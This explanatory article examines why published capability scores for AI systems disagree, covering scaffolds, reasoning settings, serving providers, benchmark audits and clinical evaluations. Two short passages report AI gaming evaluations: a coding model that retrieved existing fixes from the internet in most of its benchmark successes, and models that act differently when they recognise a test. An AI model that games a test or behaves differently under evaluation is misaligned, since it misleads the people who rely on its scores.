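# Why published capability scores for the same AI systems disagree, and how to reconcile them

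## What a published score consists of, and how far scores diverge

Developers, universities and hospitals test AI systems and publish the results as scores, such as the share of examination questions a language model answers correctly or the share of programming tasks it completes. Companies use these scores to choose products, and governments consult them when assessing risks. But published scores for what appears to be the same ability in the same system often disagree.

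*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 13 April 2026) reported that language models often fail more than 80% of the time when listing a patient's possible diagnoses. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 30 April 2026) reported that a language model does this better than physicians do. One of the papers is wrong, or the two teams measured different things.

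### The parts of a score

A headline score is the single number that a paper, press release or news report gives as a test result. It depends on the system, the set of items, the prompt, the answer format, the grader and the rule for averaging. Changing any one of these can change the score.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (2026), an audit of published test results by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, includes a score for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The company Writer ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and got an accuracy of 0.843. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, which testers run on many models. This is a third-party result because Writer did not build the model. If Moonshot AI had published it, it would be a first-party result.

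The system is whatever produced the answers, and a model's name identifies only part of it. The system includes the program that serves the model to users, such as SGLang, which Writer used to run Kimi K2 Thinking. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, can give different outputs when different providers or programs run them. The system also includes settings, such as the optional reasoning modes that Rao and colleagues left switched off. For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, it includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and repeated steps. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) therefore argues that a score for one model in one scaffold describes that configuration, and that a claim about the model alone needs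 extra support, such as tests of several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold.

An item is one question, case or task. Writer's full figure is 0.8434 with the digits 34 repeating, which fits 167 right answers out of the 198 questions in the Diamond set. The description of GPQA that Reuel and colleagues attach to the record gives 448 questions, because it covers a larger set with nearly the same name. In medicine the items are often vignettes, which are short case descriptions written for a test rather than records of real patients; Rao and colleagues used 29. An item set's case mix is its proportion of easy, hard, common and rare items, and the same system will score higher on an easier mix. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. To guard against it, Brodeur and colleagues included six cases that had never been made public.

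The prompt is the text that presents an item to the model, including any instructions. Rao and colleagues used the exact wording of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work; another tester might have added "think step by step" or a request to name the most dangerous possibilities first. The answer format is the form the model's reply must take, such as one letter, a number or free text. GPQA offers four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%, but it would score close to zero if the options were removed.

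Testers usually do this with a harness, the code that puts the items to a model, collects the answers and computes the score. IBM Research counts more than two dozen harnesses in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. They differ in small choices that their users seldom see. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, for which testers reported both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Investigators traced the 14.9-point gap to the harnesses. According to IBM Research, scores from evaluations with the same name can differ by as much as 20 points.

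A grader, which may be an answer key, a program, a person or another model, decides whether an answer is right. Free-text answers often need a rubric, a written list of criteria for awarding points. A rubric for a treatment plan might give one point for the right scan and another for stopping a harmful drug. Some tests also record the direction of an error. In tests of medical advice, under-triage means advising less urgent care than the reference answer calls for. A system can have a low overall error rate and still make most of its errors in that direction.

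The last component of a score is the rule that combines the marks into one number, usually their mean. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats this mean as an estimate of how the model would do on new items of the same kind, which is valid only if the model wasn't trained on the test items and the test has enough of them. Other rules give different numbers from the same answers. The clearest example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A tester divides the model's total prediction loss by the length of the text and takes the exponential. For Llama-2-7B, another Meta model, Batzner and colleagues get 5.47 from the same total loss when they measure length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and 8.79 when they measure it in words. In Rao and colleagues' study, the same answers yield average accuracies between 0.81 and 0.90 over all questions, and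 failure rates often above 0.80 on the questions about possible diagnoses, where any answer short of fully correct counts as a failure.

### Four claims that a number can support

People use scores to support at least four different claims about a system: how well it can do at its best, how well it does on average in ordinary use, how reliably it repeats a success, and what people achieve when they use it. Even a full description of the six parts doesn't establish which of these claims a score is meant to support.

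Claims about a system's best performance depend on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out that performance through prompts, tools and computing time. One common method is to let the system try several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a system succeeds in C of N runs, the standard estimate of pass@k is 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k), where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b runs out of a. With 2 successes in 5 runs and k = 3, only one of the ten possible trios contains no success, so pass@3 is 0.9, although the system fails in most of its runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes repeated tries by the system as it stands, and neither predicts nor bounds what further training could reach. A better prompt or better tools might also raise pass@k. A user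 benefits from one good attempt in three only if something, such as a test program, can identify it.

The natural measure for ordinary use is pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. But the average on a test matches the average in use only if both have the same mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* therefore distinguishes success on the tasks in the test from success on a stated target population. Most headline scores measure the first, but readers tend to interpret them as average success in use.

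Pass^k measures reliability as the chance that all of k attempts succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. The same agent scores about 97% (1 − 0.3³) if it needs at least one success in three attempts, but 34.3% (0.7³) if all three must succeed. Scores for real coding agents on the *SWE Atlas* benchmark (2026) fall by a factor of two to three when all three runs must pass instead of at least one.

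The flight example assumes the same success rate for every task, but real success rates vary widely between tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran current models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 58.31%. If its chance of success were the same on every task, its expected pass^20 would be about 0.002%, but the measured figure was 46.89%. The model evidently succeeds nearly always on some tasks and seldom on others, which makes it far more dependable than its average suggests, at least for a user who knows which tasks are which. By contrast, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.60%.

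GPT-5.2 passed all twenty runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but its pass^20 is 11.75% because the benchmark's formula raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes therefore still contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. Pass^20 also differs from outcome consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails on the same task. By that definition, an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

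The scores people achieve with a system can differ from all of these. Brodeur and colleagues compare results from earlier research on the six unreleased cases, where GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%. On these figures, a hospital that bought access for its doctors because of the 92% score would have gained about two points, though six cases leave wide margins of error.

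Two different scores contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity under the same conditions. Kimi-K3's 93.89% and 17.60% are both correct, and so are GPT-4's 92% and the doctors' 76%. Statisticians call the quantity a score is meant to estimate its estimand, and *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* warns against reading a ranking under one estimand as a ranking under another. Evaluators often don't state which estimand they chose. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that anyone who uses a benchmark score has already assumed which differences are meaningful and which are noise, whether or not they wrote that assumption down.

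This rule can become an excuse, since one can always find some difference in conditions. A difference explains a gap only if there is reason to think it moves scores by about that much and in that direction. The rule also doesn't protect claims that state no conditions. For example, "language models cannot list diagnoses" is false as soon as one sound test shows that a model can. Conditions tend to be omitted when results are reported to the public. Rao and colleagues wrote that failure rates often exceeded 0.80, but Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, states that all of the models failed more than 80% of the time.

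### How often published scores diverge

By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had gathered 101,955 results from 30 organisations for their audit, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results form 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party reported results, so the collection cannot show whether another party would get a different score. Second reports may exist outside the collection, but a reader who finds only one score should not assume that other parties agree with it.

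The audit sorts scores into metric groups, each covering one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring. Where several organisations reported scores in the same group, the audit flags the group if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than 5% of the length of the scale. For an accuracy between 0 and 100%, that is a gap of more than 5 points. Of the 181 groups with scores from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) exceed this threshold. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

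The same audit also gives a much smaller figure: 7.2% of the pairs that several parties reported show a gap above the threshold. Reuel and colleagues join the two percentages with the word "equivalently", but the denominators differ. The pairs with several reporting parties are 1.8% of 49,865, or about 900, and 7.2% of 900 is about 65. (These 65 pairs can contain 94 flagged groups because one pair may have several metrics.) A gap can appear only where two organisations scored a model on the same metric, and the audit has just 181 such groups. Even if every group belonged to a different pair, some 700 of the 900 pairs would have no scores to compare, yet all of them count as free of divergence in the 7.2% figure.

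Part of the reason is probably that the audit separates scores by metric. It keeps the "COT correct" score that Stanford's HELM harness reports for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, apart from plain accuracy, so two reports on the same benchmark may never be grouped together. This is sensible, but it adds pairs to the larger denominator that could not have been flagged. The 51.9% is the figure to use for how often two scores on the same metric lie far apart. The 7.2% is the share of pairs with several reporters that contain a flagged gap.

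Neither percentage is an error rate. Reuel and colleagues state that their threshold "ignores sampling variance", the chance variation in any finite test, so the audit can flag gaps that are due to chance and miss gaps that are not. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two runs will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, and the audit would flag them. With 10,000 questions, chance would almost never produce a gap of 3 points, but the audit would not flag one. The 181 groups are also not a random sample. Organisations probably re-test popular models on popular benchmarks, so the 51.9% is not a reliable estimate of how much disagreement would appear if someone repeated the other 98.2%.

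The audit also relies on software to recognise that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model, and to match benchmark and metric names in the same way. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand and found that the software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. The software creates false disagreements when it merges two different tests, and it hides real second reports when it splits one test in two.

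One of the audit's examples may be a false merger of this kind. It lists MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. If the two organisations tested different models from the family, both scores could be right.

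## Checking whether the same system was tested

A reader with two conflicting scores should first find out whether both testers ran the same system. The model's name is rarely enough to tell, because one name covers many systems, some of which score tens of points apart on the same test. It is easiest to compare the model's version and date first, then the reasoning effort and token limit, the tools, the scaffold, the company that served the model, and the product or programming interface the tester used. If the testers ran different models, the other differences matter much less.

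### Version, effort and tools

Developers can change a model and keep its name. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, gave a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a score of 76%. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), also from ARC Prize, gives the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 a score of 41% or 53% on the same puzzles, depending on the settings. OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. The company had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and had trained only the preview directly on ARC-AGI puzzles.

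Readers can usually tell which version a report covers from an exact identifier, often with a date, such as "GPT-4o (2024-11-20)", or from the word "preview". Some undated names are aliases that the developer can later point at a newer model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) used dated identifiers for models with such aliases, but Google offered none for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When a report gives only an alias, the test date is the best clue to which version was tested.

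Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. Moving o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from low to medium effort doubled its score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 21% to 42%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the o3 preview's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A token limit can lower a score by stopping a model that is still working. In November 2025, the research institute Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after models had increasingly reached the old one. It then re-ran only a selection of recent, strong models.

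High effort can also leave a test unfinished. At its highest setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. If the 63 missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize kept this run off its leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. Reports usually give the effort level as a label after the model's name, such as "high", "xhigh" or "Max". If there is no label, the cost per task can help identify the effort level. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, o3 cost $1.22 per task at low effort and $2.52 at medium.

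Reports often state whether the model had tools, because tools are well known to have a large effect on scores. *Section 6*, Anthropic's online summary of test results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them on HLE, an exam of expert-level questions. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, the same model scores 61.5% without tools and 78.9% with them.

Internet access is worth checking separately because an agent can use it to look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and blocked access to the project's change history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A careful report will state that the tester did both. If a report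 mentions neither step, the reader can't assume that the tester took them.

### Scaffold and hardware

For agents, the scaffold often matters as much as any factor listed so far. Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects.

The same model can score differently with different scaffolds, partly because it may be unable to use the tools it gets. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that some models in Epoch AI's setup often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools correctly. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in that setup, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Brand and Denain add that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than for others. A good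 scaffold can also matter more than the choice of model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with any of several automatically built scaffolds scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 did without one.

These comparisons mostly combine results from different setups. Starace instead ran a controlled experiment with hypotheses registered in advance. Five models tried 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it began. Reasoning modes were off throughout.

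The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. This went against Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, since Opus was the strongest of the three Anthropic models. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was only 6 points.

The 28-point gap may be a high estimate for two reasons. First, it leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. About 18% of Opus's runs with the planner, actor and rater did not finish, and counting those runs as wrong would lower its score from 84% to about 70% and the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out is fairer to the scaffold, unless the fault mostly affected harder questions. Second, ReAct had a web browser instead of the web search that the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor.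 Those two scaffolds both used planning, shared the same tools and improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so the tools may explain part of the apparent effect of planning.

Hardware can also change scores. A coding agent runs its commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, under six resource settings with the same harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

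Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve their tasks. Above that level, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many software packages, which exceeds a tight memory limit but fits within a loose one. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising resources to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

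A report should therefore name the scaffold, its version and the resource limits. If the scaffold is described only as "internal", readers at least know that nobody else can repeat the test. The version matters because testers improve their own software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits raised scores significantly. Benchmarks have versions too. Terminal-Bench now changes the first part of its version number whenever old results need to be rerun, for instance after a change in resources. Before it adopted this rule, a seemingly minor update from 2.0 to 2.1 raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 12.1 points, according to the data company Snorkel AI.

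### The serving company and the interface

Anyone can host a model whose parameters are public, and many companies rent out access to the same one. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different companies, averaging four runs and keeping everything else constant. The scores differed between companies for every model. Some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, some set lower output limits than they advertised, and others refused requests because they had received too many. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a failure, so an unreliable service lowered the model's score. Newer models, which testers want to publish scores for soon after release, fared worse than established ones.

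One company serving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A reader who sees identical results at different settings should suspect that the setting never reached the model.

Epoch AI normally resolves connection errors before it publishes scores, but it has made exceptions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, xAI's Grok 4 solved one of the 48 hardest problems, or 2%, and connection errors on eight others generally counted as wrong answers. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 9 out of 48, or 19%. That is very unlikely, since it solved only one of the other 40, but readers can calculate this upper limit whenever a report gives the number of failed requests.

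The programming interface can affect a model's score even when the same company serves the model. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on tau²-bench, a test of agents, when it kept its earlier reasoning from one step to the next, and 64 when it did not. On SWE-bench Verified the difference was only 2.2 points. OpenAI's Chat Completions, a widely used interface, has no way to send that reasoning back to the model, so M2 has to continue without its earlier plans and conclusions. A tester who used this interface for every model, to be fair, would have lowered M2's score much more on tau²-bench than on SWE-bench Verified.

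Testers have less control over a finished product than over a model they reach through a programming interface. Epoch AI notes that some coding agents set or adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves, and that an evaluator cannot see or correct this. If a report gives only the product's name, readers therefore cannot tell how much reasoning effort the model used. Others can repeat the test if the report names the interface and the company serving the model.

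A gap between two scores may stay unexplained if testers don't publish their prompts and sampling settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often leave out these details.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

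In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models solved around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, reported that the released model solved about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, gives both figures and notes that OpenAI tested a pre-release version. Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's test, suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computing time, or a different set of problems (possibly an early set of 180, whereas Epoch AI used 290).

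The problem set probably can't explain the gap alone. A score above 25% on the original 180 problems means at least 45 solved. The later collection had 300 problems, but Epoch AI made ten public and left them out of the test, and 10% of the remaining 290 is 29. Suppose that the 300 included all of the original 180, that every problem o3 solved for Epoch AI was one of those 180, and that o3 would also have solved all ten public problems. Even then, it would have solved only 39 of the 180, or 22%. This also assumes that o3 failed every newer problem, which is hard to believe.

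Differences in the model and its computing time are more likely to explain the FrontierMath gap. When OpenAI presented the 25% figure, its research chief Mark Chen attributed it to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had a lot of computing time for each problem. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that the released o3 could not use as much computing as the preview. The released model scored 23 to 35 points below the preview on ARC-AGI-1, though the preview's training on ARC-AGI puzzles may explain some of that drop. Nobody without access to the preview can work out how much of the FrontierMath gap comes from the model and how much from computing time or the scaffold.

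Both figures can be accurate. The 25% is what OpenAI could achieve with a model it had not released, and the 10% is the score of the model customers could use in April. It is a mistake to quote the 25% as the score of the product called o3.

Scores on the current version of FrontierMath aren't comparable with either o3 figure, because the problems have changed again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% of the problems had been affected by errors.

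### How settings changed on SWE-bench Verified

Developers also change their methods between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.5 it seems to have kept that setup, and it averaged the score over 5 trials. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 trials, at maximum effort. OpenAI was more consistent, using 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaging 4 trials where it described its method.

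The missing tasks have only a small effect on the score, though they look like the most serious difference. OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1 after leaving out 23 tasks that it said could not run on its infrastructure. Over all 500 tasks, the score would be 52.1% (0.546 × 477/500) if the model had failed all 23, and 56.7% if it had solved them all. So the omission changes the score by at most 2.5 points, and probably by much less. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks, calculated that doing the same on a public leaderboard would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

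The number of trials doesn't change the expected score, but it affects how far chance can move the reported one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores on this benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Reasoning matters more, because turning it on can raise the expected score. Both the model and the setting changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so comparing their headline scores can't separate the two effects.

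### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

Testers of agents can run every model in one standard scaffold or look for the scaffold that suits each model best. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tried both with some models on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has recommended this benchmark since February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because some of the tests in Verified were faulty. The standard scaffold was Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no special tools. CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own coding agent. The table gives the results from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* alongside the developers' own figures, in per cent.

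| Model | Terminus-2 (CAIS) | Codex (CAIS) | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not run | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not run | 51.6 |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the standard scaffold but trails it by 4.3 in the developers' figures, so a buyer could cite a published score to support choosing either model.

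Using a standard scaffold holds one large influence on scores constant. If each developer uses its own, a difference in scores may come from how well the scaffolds were built rather than from the models. Epoch AI adds that testers who adapt the scaffold to each model may be tempted to keep adjusting it until the benchmark score goes up. A simple public scaffold also makes it easier for others to repeat the test.

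Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some of them. GPT-5.4 nano scored almost 15 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex, and few of its users would choose to run it with Terminus-2. Anyone measuring a system's best performance, for example to judge whether it is dangerous, needs the stronger setup, because a low score from an unsuitable scaffold would be falsely reassuring. Epoch AI therefore recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of what AI can do.

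Testers can't be sure of finding the best scaffold just by using the developer's own. On Terminal-Bench, Snorkel AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73.9% in the standard Terminus 2 but 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI. A "best" score is the best that the tester found, and a later tester may beat it with the same model. Testers who can afford it should publish both kinds of score, as Epoch AI now does for some models on SWE-bench Verified. For those who can't, Starace suggests running the benchmark in one alternative scaffold to check whether the headline score holds up.

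## Comparing the cases: examination questions, written vignettes and real records

If two testers ran the same system and got different scores, the reader should compare the cases next. Leading language models score around 90% on medical examination questions and much lower on many tests built from clinical material. Realism may not explain the whole difference, because a test with more realistic cases often also differs in its task or grading method, or has harder cases, and any of these can lower a score.

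### What a vignette's author has already done

A vignette might describe a 74-year-old woman with a new headache, pain in her jaw when she chews and a very high result on a blood test for inflammation. A model that answers "giant cell arteritis", an inflammation of the arteries, has combined three findings correctly. But the vignette's author had already picked the relevant symptoms out of everything the woman might have said, including jaw pain that she might not have mentioned to a doctor who asked only about her head. The author also left out her old knee injury, put the facts in a sensible order and supplied the result of a test that a doctor would have had to think of ordering. The author made sure, too, that the facts point to one diagnosis, which real patients' symptoms often don't.

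*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) also says of benchmarks in general that the examiner supplies the structure of a case, whereas in a clinic someone has to build it by asking the right questions. Tests differ in how much of this work they leave to the model.

An examination question leaves the model the least to do, because it lists the possible answers. A vignette without options makes the model come up with the diagnosis itself. A published case report describes a real patient, with repeated visits, incidental findings and a documented outcome, but doctors have edited the story and journals favour unusual cases.

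A raw record adds abbreviations, unfinished sentences and notes unrelated to the current illness. It may also not establish the correct diagnosis with certainty. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) ran ten models on real hospital admissions in a low- or middle-income setting, and its reference diagnoses had to come from a panel of experts. The study also compared the models' diagnoses with those of the ward's own doctors, which gives some idea of how hard the cases were.

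In the most demanding kind of test, the model starts with little more than the patient's complaint and must ask for everything else. Testers can present cases from any source this way or all at once. They can turn an examination question into a conversation, for example, or paste a complete hospital record into a single prompt. Readers therefore need to know both where the cases came from and how the model received them.

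*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that gaps between tests and clinical use come from unstated assumptions rather than from badly designed benchmarks. Using an examination score to predict clinical performance, for instance, assumes that someone else will collect and sort the facts. More realistic cases remove some of these assumptions, but the paper adds that no benchmark can settle others, such as whether the measured outcome is a good substitute for the one that matters to patients. Some models also act differently when they recognise a test, so a score on obviously artificial cases may not carry over to real ones.

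### Examination scores and clinical scores

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. It reports that leading models score 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge, such as licensing examinations, and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. These are ranges of published results, which the review did not pool because the benchmarks measure performance in too many different ways.

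The practice benchmarks differ from the examinations in more than realism. The lowest practice score, 45.82%, comes from DiagnosisArena, which uses 1,113 cases from ten leading medical journals and is probably harder than a licensing examination. The 60% on HealthBench is a rubric score for replies in health conversations, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the replies were wrong. The 69.67% on MedAgentBench is the share of tasks that a model completed in a simulated electronic records system.

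The review's distinction between knowledge tests and practice tests is also unclear. It classes a set of questions from the Swedish licensing examination as a practice test. On another practice test, it reports maximum scores of 0.912 for safety and 0.861 for effectiveness, well above the 69% it gives as the top of the range. The review is good evidence that models do worse on many newer medical tests, but it can't show how much of the drop is due to those tests being more realistic.

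In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks made from clinical text in nine languages. Most of the text came from patient records and case reports, and the rest from online consultations. The study's press release, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, states that the highest-performing model scored as high as 92 on medical examinations but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Wu and colleagues report those scores for two different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the examination and 44.2 on BRIDGE, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE.

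The mix-up hardly changes the gap. It matters more that the BRIDGE score averages results on different scales. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 on tasks that ask whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That is close to its examination score, and these tasks, like examination questions, offer a few fixed answers. It scored 9.9 on tasks that ask for the standard code for a disease or other medical term. Both results were the best of any model.

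Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) concluded from the best model's average score of 44.8 that it "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks". An average can't support that conclusion, because a model could average 44.8 by scoring 100 on 39 of the 87 tasks and 0 on the other 48, or by scoring 44.8 on every task.

Part of the shortfall must come from models not knowing what kind of answer each task requires, rather than from trouble understanding clinical language. Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to each prompt without making the clinical text any easier, and 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. BRIDGE is more useful for choosing a model for one kind of task than for measuring the gap between performance on examinations and in patient care.

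Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, tested whether the models that do best on examinations also do best in clinical evaluations. They collected 702 clinical results for 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. The best predictor was MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing examination, with a rank correlation of 0.59. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ignores how high the scores are, so it would still be 1 if every model scored exactly 40 points lower in the clinical evaluations than on the examination. The 0.59 is therefore relevant to choosing between models, but it can't show whether scores drop from 90% to 50%.

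Kim and Yoon describe their clinical results as "real-world", but 39% came from vignettes, 23% from quizzes and 16% from specialist board examinations. Two thirds came from multiple-choice tests, so the study largely compares one examination with others. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with results on board questions, 0.54 with those on vignettes and only 0.28 with those on extracting information from clinical text, so the correlation with everyday clinical work may well be below 0.59. These values are rough because the average evaluation covered only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

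Models can still perform well on more realistic material. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, also tested a model on real emergency-department cases, and it outperformed the attending physicians.

### The same task with different cases

To measure the effect of the cases, a tester has to keep the task and the grading the same. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 468 cases from four sources, including published case reports and American and Indian examination questions. They asked 15 models to diagnose every case and graded all the answers the same way. When the models had to ask for the facts, most averaged more than 50% on the examination cases, while average accuracy on the case reports was below 35%.

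Since the task and grading were the same, the gap of at least 15 points must come from the cases. Zhan and colleagues attribute it to the long, disordered narratives of real reports, which mix important facts with irrelevant ones. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because they had a language model sort every case into the same six sections, such as the chief complaint and the physical examination, before the test, and the tested models then received only what they asked for. These steps removed much of the disorder. Case reports also tend to describe rarer diseases, and the models may have seen the examination questions in training. Either could explain the gap equally well.

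### The same cases, whole and through questioning

The best way to isolate the effect of questioning is to test models on the same cases both ways, once with the whole case provided and once where they have to ask for the information. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the share of exactly correct diagnoses was 12.75 percentage points lower on average when models had to ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 65.2% to 49.4%.

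Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, made the same comparison with 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the questioning version, the model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. It then has up to 50 turns, and in each it can question a simulated patient, request an examination or test, or give its final diagnosis. The patient is a language model that follows a script made from the case report. A separate program returns the test results documented in the report and tells the model that any other test is unavailable. In the whole-case version, the model gets the full script and all the results, including images, in one prompt. The same grader judges both versions.

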